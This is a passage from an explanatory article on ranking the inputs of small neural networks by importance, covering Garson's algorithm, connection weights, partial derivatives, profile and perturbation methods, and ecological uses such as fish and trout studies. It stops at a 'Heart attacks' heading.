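# Ranking the inputs of a neural network by importance: the methods, their limits and what replaced them

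## Small neural networks and the question of which inputs matter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model that turns input numbers into one or more outputs by passing them through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it, and training sets the weights from examples. During the 1990s, ecologists, hydrologists and physicians took up small networks to predict fish counts, river flows and diagnoses. They also wanted to know which inputs mattered, so researchers devised ways to score each input's importance, many of them calculated directly from the weights.

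Researchers still ask which inputs matter, but now they also ask it about image classifiers and language models with billions of weights. Some have stopped ranking inputs and instead try to work out what calculation the weights perform.

### From inputs to output

A typical early case is a study of Lake Pareloup in southwest France, *The use of artificial neural networks to assess fish abundance* (Brosse, Guegan and colleagues, 1999). The researchers counted the fish at 306 points near the shore, then tried to predict the density of one kind of fish from eight measurements: depth, distance from the bank, slope of the bottom, cover of flooded vegetation, and the percentages of boulders, pebbles, gravel and mud. Their network had one input for each measurement, a single middle layer of ten units and one output. Modellers call the middle layer "hidden" because its values are neither measured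 data nor the prediction.

A network of this shape calculates

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j g(w_j·x + c_j)

Here x is the list of input values for one case, x_1 to x_n, and f(x) is the prediction. The vector w_j holds the weights from the inputs to hidden unit j, with w_ji the weight from input i, and w_j·x is the weighted sum w_j1 x_1 + … + w_jn x_n. Hidden unit j adds a constant c_j, its bias, to this sum and applies a nonlinear function g, often the logistic function g(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The network multiplies each unit's result by a weight v_j, sums these products over all hidden units (Σ_j), and adds the output's bias b. Some versions also apply g at the output, as Lek and Guegan (1999) did in *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

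The fish network has 101 adjustable numbers: 8 × 10 weights into the hidden layer, 10 weights out of it and 11 biases.

Training starts from small random weights and runs through cases with known outcomes, comparing the network's output with the true value. The usual method, backpropagation, works out how the error depends on each weight and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. This repeats until the error is small enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

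### Why a weight is not a regression coefficient

Most of these researchers already used linear regression, which predicts an outcome as β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_n x_n, with one coefficient for each variable. If the coefficient for depth is 2, one more unit of depth raises the prediction by 2, regardless of the starting depth or the values of the other variables. As Brosse and colleagues point out, the coefficient is the partial derivative of the prediction with respect to its variable. Once the analyst has put the variables on a common scale, the coefficients give a rough comparison of each variable's influence with the others held constant.

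Regression and networks are close relatives. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 1 of 7*, treats simple linear regression as a special case, a minimal network with only two units and a bias. What separates the larger networks from regression is the nonlinear function in the hidden layer. The slope of the network's output with respect to input i is

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j w_ji g′(w_j·x + c_j)

where g′ is the slope of g. Suppose g simply passed its argument through unchanged. Then g′ would equal 1 everywhere, the slope would be the constant Σ_j v_j w_ji, and the whole network would reduce to a linear regression with that number as the coefficient of x_i. With an S-shaped g this no longer works. The input reaches the output through every hidden unit, and how much each route contributes depends on where the current case falls on that unit's curve.

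A toy network with one input and two hidden units shows the difference. Let x be water depth, scaled so that 0 is a middling depth, and let f(x) = g(4x + 4) − g(4x − 4). The output is almost 0 at x = −3, about 0.96 at x = 0, and almost 0 again at x = 3, as it might be for a fish that avoids both shallow and deep water. The slope is close to +1 at x = −1 and close to −1 at x = 1, so no single coefficient describes the effect of depth. A straight line fitted to data spread evenly along the curve would have a slope of zero, and an analyst relying on it would drop depth from the model.

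When a network has more than one input, each hidden unit adds its inputs together before applying g, so the effect of depth can also vary with the vegetation, the slope of the bottom and every other input in the sum. Modellers wanted this flexibility because it lets a network represent interactions that nobody specified in advance, but it means that the effect of one input has no fixed size.

The size of a weight also depends on the input's unit of measurement. Sarle notes that changing the weights and biases can undo any rescaling of the inputs and leave the outputs unchanged. If depth is recorded in centimetres rather than metres, weights one hundredth as large give the same predictions. Regression coefficients have the same weakness. Standardising the variables fixes it in both cases, but doesn't stop the slope from changing from case to case.

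Brosse and colleagues concluded that nobody had a theoretical or practical way to interpret the weights accurately, and that networks were generally better suited to prediction than to explanation. They then ranked their eight variables with Garson's algorithm, which computes a score from the absolute sizes of the weights. Many other users also thought their networks were hard to interpret but had scientific questions that required an interpretation.

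### The black-box complaint

They put up with the difficulty because the networks often predicted well. In the Lake Pareloup study, regression found no significant fit for two of the six fish populations. Its best correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.70, and it sometimes predicted negative numbers of fish. The networks' correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

Those correlations come from the same data that trained the networks, and 101 adjustable numbers can fit 306 samples rather closely whether or not the pattern is real. Brosse and colleagues got better evidence by leaving out each sample in turn and predicting it from the rest. The networks still had smaller errors than the regression for some species, but not for all. For young roach, the network's sum of squared errors on the left-out samples was 11.98, against 70.74 for the regression on data it had already fitted.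 For young gudgeon, which were scarce, the sum was 2.65 for the network and 1.04 for the regression.

The regressions also gave results that the ecologists did not believe. Their coefficients implied that young roach and gudgeon became more abundant with depth, but young fish usually avoid deep water. Flooded vegetation was never significant, even though ecologists consider it one of the main things young fish look for. A model that predicted better might have got these relationships right, but the researchers needed some way to see the relationships it had learned.

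Lek and Guegan, who organised a workshop on ecological uses of neural networks in Toulouse in 1998, themselves described the network as a "black box" approach with great predictive capacity. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, trace the label to a belief that networks offer little insight into what each variable contributes to the prediction. The phrase did not mean that anything was secret. Anyone with the trained model could print out all 101 numbers; the trouble was that the printout did not answer an ecologist's question. (Philosophers have since drawn finer distinctions about opacity.)

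The complaint was much the same in medicine. Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998), in *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs*, gave the example of a network that predicts coronary heart disease from chest pain, features of an electrocardiogram and other findings. The network may predict excellently and still leave the physician unable to tell which findings counted most towards the diagnosis. Sargent, in *Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches*, described a trade-off in which networks can detect nonlinear effects and interactions that nobody had defined beforehand, but are harder to interpret. This mattered particularly to epidemiologists, because much of their work is separating the effect of one risk factor from another. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) trained networks on two strong determinants of disease and mapped how the hidden units divided the space of possible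 patients. They speculated that networks would be useful for recognising patterns but would do badly on problems that involve distinct effects of distinguishable predictors.

Hydrologists worried more about models that predicted well for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert warned that chance correlations in the data can lead a network to learn an incorrect relationship, and they used artificial data to show that the usual error measures may not reveal it. They generated a time series in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus random noise. One network received only those three earlier values and had no hidden units. Another received the previous fifteen values and had two hidden units. Their typical errors against the noisy series were 0.544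 and 0.542, so the network with twelve useless inputs appeared very slightly better. That network gave its largest overall connection weights to the values twelve and thirteen steps back, which were not used to generate the series.

Kingston and colleagues saw looking inside a network as a way to check it. If hydrologists could extract the relationship it had modelled, they could compare that relationship with what they already knew of the physics. Ecologists had tried something similar. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks* (1996), researchers fed invented combinations of eight environmental variables into a network, watched how the predicted number of trout changed, and compared the responses with field observations. They took the similarities as grounds for trusting the model.

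Researchers hoped a ranking would help them check the model and give them a publishable result about fish, rivers or patients. A ranking also looked familiar, because it resembled the table of coefficients from a regression.

### Three meanings of importance

The "importance" of an input can mean at least three different things. Suppose a forecaster trains a small network on daily records from one weather station. The network uses the barometer reading, humidity and wind direction to predict the chance of rain the next day. Whether the barometer reading is important can depend on which meaning is used.

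One way to find out is to type a lower reading into the model, leave the other inputs alone and see whether the forecast changes. This tests what changes the network's output, and the whole experiment takes place inside the computer. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) use this sense of importance in *Neural Network Attributions*. They treat the network itself as a causal model, a set of equations in which some quantities determine others, and calculate the causal effect of each input on the output. The setting is unusually favourable for causal inference, because the analyst knows the entire mechanism and nothing in it is random. Even so, the answer is far from obvious in a complex system, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) points out. The toy fish network shows part of the reason, since the effect of a change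 in depth depends on the starting depth and the size of the change, and someone has to choose both.

The forecaster might instead want to know whether the barometer is worth keeping. To find out, the forecaster can delete its readings from the records, train a new network without them and compare the two networks' errors on days that were not used to train either one. The difference in error measures how much the barometer improves prediction, given the other variables available. If a second barometer hangs beside the first and both readings are included, removing either one barely increases the error, because the other supplies the same information, but removing both may increase it a lot. Yet a network trained on both could respond strongly to the first barometer and hardly at all to the second. The first would then greatly affect that network's output, even though the forecaster could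 achieve nearly the same accuracy without it.

Ohno-Machado and Bialek found that an input's importance can depend on which other inputs the model uses, even in ordinary regression. They had 460 training cases of breast cell samples, each graded on nine features. Each feature predicted malignancy when used alone, and uniformity of cell size predicted it best. But when they started with all nine features and repeatedly removed the least useful one, uniformity of cell size was among the first to go. Both results were calculated correctly, and they presumably differed because the remaining features carried much of the same information as uniformity of cell size.

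Neither experiment shows what makes it rain. Pushing the barometer's needle down would not change the weather. Low-pressure weather systems both lower the reading and bring rain, so the reading predicts rain very well without causing it. A cause can also be a poor predictor. Moisture in the air is a cause of rain, but at a station where the humidity hardly varies, humidity records would do little to separate wet days from dry ones, and a network could manage without them.

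People who ask for a ranking may need any of these answers. A hospital that wants to shorten its list of tests needs to know which tests improve prediction when added to the ones it will keep. A physician choosing what to treat needs to know which inputs are causes. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a quirk of the records needs to know which inputs change its output, and a spurious input that scores high on that measure is what they are looking for.

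The data from Lake Pareloup show how easily the answers can be confused. Brosse and colleagues originally recorded the percentages of both sand and mud at each sampling point, but dropped sand because its correlation with mud was −0.98. This is a standard precaution and reduces predictive accuracy very little. But any importance a method then assigns to mud could be due to mud itself, to the absence of sand or to something that varies with both, and a lake manager considering spreading sand along the shore would need to know which. Garson's algorithm uses only the weights of a trained network, so without further assumptions about the lake it can at most indicate what changes that network's output.

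## How the ranking methods calculate importance

Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method do arithmetic on the trained weights. The partial-derivative method calculates slopes. Other methods feed altered inputs into the network and record how the output moves, or train a new network without one of the inputs. One small network with three inputs is enough to show how each of them works and how far apart their answers can be:

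f(x) = tanh(2x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − tanh(2x_1 − x_3)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1. Hidden unit A has input weights of 2, 1 and 1, and an output weight of 1. Hidden unit B has input weights of 2, 0 and −1, and an output weight of −1. All biases are 0.

### Garson's algorithm

G. David Garson published his algorithm in 1991 in the magazine *AI Expert*. Goh described it in 1995 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Engineering*, and later users often cite the two together. The algorithm looks at the weights entering each hidden unit, ignores their signs, and works out what share of them belongs to each input. In its most widely copied form it has four steps:

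1. For each hidden unit j and input i, multiply the input weight by the output weight and take the absolute size, |w_ji v_j|.
2. Divide each product by the sum of the products for that hidden unit, so that the unit's shares add up to 1.
3. Add up each input's shares over all the hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs and express the result as a percentage.

As a formula, input i first receives the sum

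S_i = Σ_j ( |w_ji v_j| / Σ_k |w_jk v_j| )

and its importance is 100 × S_i / Σ_k S_k.

In the example, the weights into unit A have sizes 2, 1 and 1, so the three inputs get shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. The weights into unit B have sizes 2, 0 and 1, so the shares are 66.7%, 0% and 33.3%. Garson's algorithm averages the shares over the two units and rates input 1 at 58.3%, input 2 at 12.5% and input 3 at 29.2%.

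The calculation is quick and needs neither the data nor further training, which *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives as the method's key advantage. The percentages can also help in deciding which inputs to keep. *Feature Subset Selection for Software Cost Modelling and Estimation* (2012) used the algorithm to eliminate the inputs that contributed least to predicting the cost of software projects.

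Because Garson's algorithm takes absolute sizes, it adds together effects that should partly offset each other, as Kingston and colleagues explain. An input may, for example, raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Input 1 in the example is an extreme case. It enters both hidden units with a weight of 2, and the output weights have opposite signs. When inputs 2 and 3 are both 0, the two units cancel exactly and the output stays at 0 whatever the value of input 1.

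### The output weight that cancels

The output weight v_j also cancels out of the formula above, because it appears in every product for hidden unit j, in both the numerator and the denominator. This leaves each input weight as a share of the unit's total input weight, so every hidden unit counts equally, however little it contributes to the output.

Kingston and colleagues' equations have this property. So does the formula in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021), which applies it to a network that predicts radon levels in an underground physics laboratory. The code for *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a function in the R package NeuralNetTools, multiplies by the output weights and then divides them out again. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic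 System for Dye Decolorization*, a study of enzymes that remove dye, gives the full formula and then simplifies it to one with no output weight. The researchers present this step as a convenience and go on to use the algorithm.

If we add a hidden unit C to the example, with input weights 0, 8 and 0 and output weight 0.001, the function gains the term 0.001 × tanh(8x_2), so no prediction can change by more than 0.001. But the formula assigns unit C's whole share to input 2, which moves from last place to first. The importances become 38.9%, 41.7% and 19.4%. If the output weight were exactly 0, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no answer.

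The cancellation also means that the ranking can't depend on the choice of output. If one network predicts both trout and roach from the same hidden units, the two predictions differ only in their output weights and output biases, so the formula would give the same ranking for both fish. The NeuralNetTools function doesn't produce a ranking in this case, because it stops with an error message if the network has more than one output.

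Other versions keep the output weight. One multiplies each hidden unit's shares by the size of its output weight before adding them up:

S_i = Σ_j |v_j| × ( |w_ji| / Σ_k |w_jk| )

Another leaves out the shares altogether and adds the sizes of the products along every path from the input to the output:

P_i = Σ_j |w_ji| × |v_j|

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes Garson's algorithm in this last form, as a multiplication of weight matrices with all the signs removed. Both versions barely notice unit C:

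| Version of Garson's formula | Inputs 1, 2 and 3, units A and B only | Inputs 1, 2 and 3, with unit C added |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, output weight cancels | 58.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% | 38.9%, 41.7%, 19.4% |
| Shares, multiplied by size of output weight | 58.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% | 58.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% |
| Sums of path products, no shares | 57.1%, 14.3%, 28.6% | 57.1%, 14.4%, 28.5% |

The two share-based versions agree on the original network only because both of its output weights have size 1.

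In a network with a linear output, the path-product score P_i is also an upper limit on how steeply the output can respond to input i, because neither tanh nor the logistic function has a slope above 1. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* proves a limit of this kind for the influence of hidden units. In the example the limits are 4, 1 and 2. The slope for input 1 is the difference between two quantities that each lie between 0 and 2, so its size never exceeds 2. The limit of 4 is correct but twice as high as it needs to be, because it ignores the opposite signs.

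It is hard to establish which version Garson himself published. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes note that his article is not available and refer readers to Goh and to Olden and colleagues for the details. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), Goh modified the algorithm, but the paper doesn't describe the change. The cancelling version probably comes from Goh's appendix, because the NeuralNetTools help page cites that appendix for the detailed procedure and the package's code cancels the output weight. In prose descriptions, the algorithm often divides each hidden unit's output weight among the inputs, which fits the version that keeps that weight. Garson may have kept the output weight and Goh's procedure may have cancelled it, but this is an inference from second-hand accounts.

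Printed versions of the formula also differ in small ways. Kingston and colleagues state that the algorithm uses absolute values, but their equations have no absolute-value signs. Following those equations exactly would give the three inputs of the original example scores of 125%, 12.5% and −37.5%. In *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, the formula under Garson's name sums over all the inputs that feed a unit in the next layer, so as written it would score that unit and not an input. Readers therefore can't reproduce a published "Garson" ranking from the method's name alone.

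### Connection weights

Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, kept the signs. Their score for input i, which Kingston and colleagues call its overall connection weight, is

C_i = Σ_j w_ji v_j

In the example, input 1 scores 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Input 2 scores 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, and input 3 scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The connection-weight method therefore ranks input 1 last, with no importance, while Garson's algorithm ranks it first by a wide margin. Adding unit C changes only the score of input 2, from 1 to 1.008.

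A positive score suggests that raising the input raises the output, and a negative score suggests that raising it lowers the output. The scores have no fixed scale and, according to the NeuralNetTools documentation, should be compared only between inputs of the same network. Olden and colleagues found this method more accurate than Garson's on artificial data with a known answer.

C_i is the regression coefficient that input i would have if the hidden units were linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* treats the connection-weight method as the nearest equivalent of regression coefficients. With S-shaped hidden units, C_i is still the slope of the output at any point where every hidden unit has a slope of 1. In the example, this happens at the origin, where the output's slopes are exactly 0, 1 and 2.

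At the point (0, 2, 0), by contrast, the slope for input 1 is about −1.86, the steepest of the three. Raising input 1 from 0 to 0.5 there lowers the output from 0.96 to 0.23. So input 1 has no effect when the other two inputs are 0 and a strong effect when input 2 is 2. A score of 0 misses the strong effect, while a score of 58.3% doesn't show that the effect depends on the other inputs.

The method also ignores the biases and the shape of the hidden units' curves, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. Garson's algorithm ignores them too. The sample weights on the NeuralNetTools help page show how much this can matter. They describe a network with two inputs and two hidden units, in which one hidden unit has a bias of 13.12 and input weights of 1.49 and 0.16. If the units are logistic, that bias puts this one so far along the flat top of its curve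 that its output is practically constant, staying above 0.999 for any inputs between −3 and 3. Only the other hidden unit responds to the inputs, and its weights of −0.19 and −0.16 give them nearly equal effects, in a ratio of about 54 to 46. Garson's algorithm, in the package's version, gives 72% and 28%. The connection weights are −0.93 and −0.21, which is even more uneven.

The method extends easily to several hidden layers. The analyst works backwards from the output weights, multiplying each of a unit's outgoing weights by the score of the unit it leads to and adding the results to get the unit's own score. An input's score is the signed sum of the products of the weights along every path from it to the output. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* presents the calculation in this form and adds a variant that multiplies each score by the input's value in a particular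 case, so that the result describes one prediction instead of the whole network.

### The randomization test

A connection weight of 0.5 may be large in one network and trivial in another, and even a network trained on pure noise ends up with weights that aren't zero. Olden and Jackson therefore proposed a test of whether a score is larger than chance would produce. Kingston and colleagues used a variation of it, which for the inputs runs as follows:

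1. Train a network on the real data and record the connection weight C_i of each input.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, so that the inputs of one case are paired with the outcome of another.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record its connection weights.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Count an input as significant if its original score is greater than 95% of its scores from the shuffled data.

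Shuffling breaks every relationship between the inputs and the outcomes but leaves the inputs and the spread of the outcomes unchanged, so the scores from the shuffled data show what training produces when there is nothing to learn. Step 5 has to be read as comparing absolute sizes or checking both ends of the distribution, because a strongly negative score could never exceed 95% of the shuffled ones, and Kingston and colleagues kept inputs with negative scores.

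They applied the same idea to hidden units, using a modified version of Garson's algorithm that divides each input's products among the hidden units. Here the output weight doesn't cancel, because the hidden units have different output weights. In the three-unit example, this score gives unit C about 0.3% of the importance. The researchers then removed the inputs and hidden units that failed the test, trained the smaller network, and repeated the procedure until everything left was significant. With their artificial time series, this took four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with backpropagation. The first round produced the network mentioned earlier, with twelve useless inputs and a deceptively good error.

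The test takes a lot of computation, since each shuffle requires a new network and each round of pruning requires a new set of shuffles. It also has the multiple comparisons problem. If none of fifteen inputs matters and each has a 5% chance of passing, a single round will let through 0.75 useless inputs on average.

A small score can fail the test for reasons unrelated to chance. Input 1 in the worked example has a connection weight of exactly 0, so its score would not stand out from the shuffled scores however much data the analyst collected. The test makes the connection weight a better guide to whether the network has learned a pattern, but it doesn't change the definition of importance.

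### Partial derivatives

The partial-derivative method goes back to Dimopoulos and colleagues in 1995. Unlike the weight-based scores, it takes into account where each case falls on the hidden units' curves. The analyst calculates the slope of the output with respect to each input at each case in the data, then summarises the slopes over all the cases. The slope formula from the previous section is the connection-weight formula with each hidden unit's term multiplied by g′, the unit's slope at that case. When the output unit is logistic as well, the sum is also multiplied by y(1 − y), where y is the prediction. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, de Oña and Garrido (2014) trained such networks on a survey of bus passengers in Granada and used the average slope over the training cases as each variable's score.

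An average keeps the sign, but positive and negative slopes can cancel. Squaring the slopes before adding them, as other versions of the method do, prevents this and loses the sign. Suppose the data for the worked example consisted of just three cases:

| Case (x_1, x_2, x_3) | Slope for input 1 | Slope for input 2 | Slope for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | −1.86 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
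| (1, −2, 0) | 1.86 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Average slope | 0 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Sum of squared slopes | 6.91 | 2.00 | 6.29 |

Input 1 ranks last by average slope, with a score of 0, but first by squared slopes. The network and data are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on which summary the analyst chooses.

The individual slopes are more informative than either total. An ecologist can plot them against an input's values to see whether its effect changes direction, as it does in the earlier toy network, where the fish avoid both shallow and deep water. But a slope describes only the effect of a very small change. If the curve is flat around most cases, an input can have slopes close to zero almost everywhere and still change the output a lot when it crosses a threshold between the cases.

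### Profile and perturbation

Analysts can also use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and observing how the network's output changes. *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, a magazine article on the method, contrasts networks with expert systems, which reason from written rules. A user can ask an expert system which rules it applied, but a network holds only numerical weights. Varying the inputs at least shows how each one affects the current output. De Oña and Garrido point out that sensitivity analysis also works on other kinds of model, because it doesn't use the weights.

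In the profile method, which Lek and colleagues developed in the mid-1990s, the analyst varies one input across its range and holds the others fixed. De Oña and Garrido divided the range into ten equal intervals, which gives eleven values. At each value they set all the other inputs to their minimum, then to their lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum, and took the median of the five predictions. These medians form a curve for each input, and De Oña and Garrido scored the input's importance by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

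The curve can show thresholds and peaks that a single number can't. However, taking the median of the five predictions can erase an effect that depends on the other inputs. Suppose all three inputs in the worked example are spread evenly between −2 and 2, so the other inputs are held at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn. At any value of input 1, the two low settings give negative predictions, the middle setting gives 0, and the two high settings give positive ones. The median is always 0, so the profile is flat and input 1 gets no importance. Yet with the other inputs held at 2, changing input 1 moves the output between 0.04 and 1.99. The profile function in NeuralNetTools avoids this problem by drawing a separate curve for each setting of the other inputs.

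Holding several inputs at their minimum or maximum together also creates combinations that may never occur. In Lake Pareloup, the percentages of boulders, pebbles, gravel and mud could hardly all be at their maximum at one point. The network will still produce a prediction for such a combination, but its training provides no basis for that prediction.

The perturbation method keeps the inputs closer to the real cases. The analyst adds noise to one input, leaves the others at their recorded values, and measures how much the outputs change. De Oña and Garrido used noise of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the input's original value, and calculated the mean squared difference between the outputs before and after. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures the size of an input's effect but not its direction.

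The ranking can depend on how the size of the disturbance is chosen. If each input is changed by a percentage of its value, a case in which the input is 0 contributes nothing to that input's score. At the point (0, 2, 0) in the worked example, this rule leaves input 1 unchanged, although it has the steepest slope there. Increasing input 2 by half, from 2 to 3, raises the output by only 0.03, but that is enough to put input 2 ahead. If 0.5 were added to each input instead, input 1 would have by far the largest effect.

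Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed a related method that randomizes the inputs of a trained network one after another and estimates from the results how much each contributes. Olden and Jackson's test instead shuffles the outcome and repeats the training after every shuffle.

### Removing inputs and removing weights

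Stepwise removal measures how much the network's error increases without an input. In the backward form, the analyst trains a network with all the inputs, then trains another network without each input in turn. The analyst discards the input whose absence increases the error least and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. The later an input is removed, the higher it ranks. In the forward form, the analyst trains a network on each input alone, keeps the input that gives the lowest error, and then adds the input that reduces the error most at each step.

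With the eight measurements from Lake Pareloup, a complete backward run requires training 36 networks: one with all eight inputs, eight with seven inputs, seven with six, and so on down to two with a single input. A faster variant trains only one network and replaces each input in turn with its average value. This measures how much the existing network depends on the input, but not whether a new network could perform well without it.

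The worked example doesn't include enough information to calculate a stepwise score. The formula for f determines every weight, slope and response, but not how the inputs vary together in the data or how much error a new network would make.

Engineers developed similar calculations to make networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying the signal from each input and hidden unit by a coefficient, where 1 leaves the unit working normally and 0 removes it. They estimated the unit's relevance from how the error responds to a small change in the coefficient near 1, so they could score a unit without removing it. The estimate fluctuated strongly during training, so they smoothed it with a running average that gave the previous estimate a weight of 0.8 and the newest value a weight of 0.2.

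*Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) scores each weight by estimating how much the training error would rise if that weight were set to zero. The estimate is ½ h w², where w is the weight and h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. A large weight can have a low score if the error is insensitive to it. Weights with low scores are candidates for deletion, and the network can be retrained afterwards.

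Such scores rank weights, but an analyst can convert them into scores for input variables. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) describes a family of methods that add up the increases in error from separately removing each weight that leaves an input. The total may differ from the increase in error from removing the input altogether, because deleting several weights together can raise the error by more or less than the sum of the separate increases.

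Pruning by weight can also show which hidden units use an input, which a ranking of inputs leaves out. *Elagage d'un perceptron multicouches* (2008), a French paper on pruning, observes that an input may be useful to one hidden unit and superfluous to another. An algorithm that can only keep or delete whole inputs must then either lose a variable that the network partly uses or keep connections that encourage overfitting. The paper therefore proposes testing each weight and bias separately. In the worked example, input 2 is connected to unit A but not to unit B, which none of the three-number rankings shows.

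### What each method needs, and where to find it

| Method | What it needs | Keeps the sign? | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | Weights | No | NeuralNetTools, kindling |
| Connection weights | Weights | Yes | NeuralNetTools, kindling, innsight |
| Randomization test | Weights, data and repeated retraining | Yes, if it uses connection weights | Analyst's own code |
| Partial derivatives | Weights and data | Yes for average slopes, no for squared ones | R packages for sensitivity analysis, and general deep-learning libraries |
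| Profile | A working network and the range of each input | Yes, in the shape of the curve | NeuralNetTools |
| Perturbation | A working network and data | No | Analyst's own code |
| Stepwise removal | Data and repeated retraining | No | Analyst's own code |

"Analyst's own code" usually means a short loop around the function that makes predictions or trains the network.

The weight-based methods remain easy to obtain. The R package kindling, which trains neural networks, offers both Garson's algorithm and connection weights, according to its March 2026 documentation. The documentation describes the Garson function as inherited from NeuralNetTools, but the two packages calculate importance differently. NeuralNetTools uses the shares in which the output weight cancels, and accepts only one hidden layer. The kindling code adds up path products, keeps the output weights, and accepts several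 layers. On the worked example with unit C, NeuralNetTools would rank input 2 first with 41.7%, while kindling would rank it last with 14.4%.

Plotting the scores can also remove their signs. The connection-weight function in kindling returns positive and negative scores, but if the user requests them through vip, a general R package for plotting variable importance, the code converts them to absolute values. The chart then doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

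## What users of the rankings claimed in ecology and medicine

Ecologists used these scores to say which features of a stream favour trout and which climates suit an insect pest, and physicians used them to say which findings point to a heart attack. Nobody knew how much each input mattered, so they couldn't check whether a ranking was correct. Most of them compared it with what people in their field already believed.

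### Trout in the Pyrenees

For *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, researchers divided 51 sites on 13 rivers in the French Pyrenees into 232 short stretches and caught about 12,000 trout by electrofishing, which stuns fish with an electric current. The eight inputs for each stretch were elevation, depth, water speed at the surface and at the bottom, the percentages of the area with shelter, with any kind of cover and with deep water, and the Froude number. The Froude number is the water's mean speed divided by the square root of the product of depth and gravitational acceleration. A network with eight hidden units accounted for 88% of the variation in trout density.

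The researchers then drew a profile for each input. Elevation had the largest effect. Predicted density was highest between 600 and 1,000 metres, fell steeply up to 1,300 metres and stayed level up to 1,900. It rose with shelter until shelter covered about 2% of the area, and then levelled off. Water speed at the bottom also had a large effect, and depth had the least.

According to the abstract, results like these suggest that the models can provide "a clear identification and hierarchization of the factors" that influence trout. The researchers are more cautious in the discussion, where they call the attempt preliminary, warn against taking the curves too literally, and say that for now they can judge the method only by comparing its results with existing knowledge.

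The researchers found a good deal of agreement between the network's results and existing knowledge, though they had a lot of that knowledge to choose from. According to studies of individual trout, depth is one of the main things that determine where a fish settles, but the network responded only weakly to depth. The researchers pointed instead to an earlier analysis of whole stretches of river, which had found no relationship between mean depth and the number of trout. For the speed of the water at the bottom, however, they cited the preferences of individual trout.

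The weak response to depth may also come from the choice of inputs. The Froude number halves if a stream becomes four times as deep at the same mean speed, and predicted trout density fell as the Froude number rose. But the profile for depth held the Froude number fixed, so it left out any effect depth has through that number. Without the Froude number as an input, the network might have shown a much larger effect of depth in the same rivers.

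### Spawning beds and lake fish

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on one problem, predicting the density of brown trout redds (nests that females dig in gravel) from habitat characteristics. They preferred the partial-derivative method because it gave the most complete results, and put the profile method second because it showed the shape of each input's effect. Perturbation and a method based on the weights ranked the inputs well but were unstable. The three stepwise methods came last, and the classical version was the worst of them.

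None of these judgements is about accuracy. Gevrey and colleagues had real trout data and no correct ranking to compare with, so they could only ask how much each method told them, how clearly the inputs stood apart and whether the answer stayed the same. Instability is a fair objection, since a method that gives several different orders for the same problem can't be right every time. But a stable method can give the same wrong order every time. (Olden, Joy and Death soon replied with simulated data for which they knew the right answer.)

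Two of the stepwise methods gave exactly the same result. One removed an input's weights from the trained network, and the other fixed the input at its mean. If the inputs were standardised to a mean of 0, these are the same operation, because an input of 0 adds nothing to any hidden unit's sum. The agreement between the two methods would then not be independent confirmation of the result.

Olden and Jackson demonstrated their randomization test on fish in lakes, and argued that removing connections no stronger than chance would make the rest of the network much easier to interpret. They compared the network with one trained on shuffled data, so the test didn't depend on what ecologists expected to see. The test could show that the network had learned a pattern in the data, but not that the pattern was true of fish.

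Brosse and colleagues trained ten networks for each of six fish populations in Lake Pareloup and averaged the scores from Garson's algorithm. Flooded vegetation and distance from the bank were the main influences on young roach, perch, rudd and pike. Distance from the bank accounted for more than half of the total score for young gudgeon, and depth and distance were the main influences on adult perch. The scores varied little among the ten networks, and the researchers considered the results for all six populations consistent with the ecological literature.

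They had rejected the regressions partly because these implied that young roach and gudgeon became more abundant with depth. Garson's percentages have no sign, so they could not show whether the networks had the same mistake.

Brosse and colleagues also listed distance from the bank, flooded vegetation and depth as three inputs that ecologists usually consider essential for young fish. In their network results, they didn't name depth as a main influence on any of the young fish, but they didn't count this against the ranking.

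### Heart attacks

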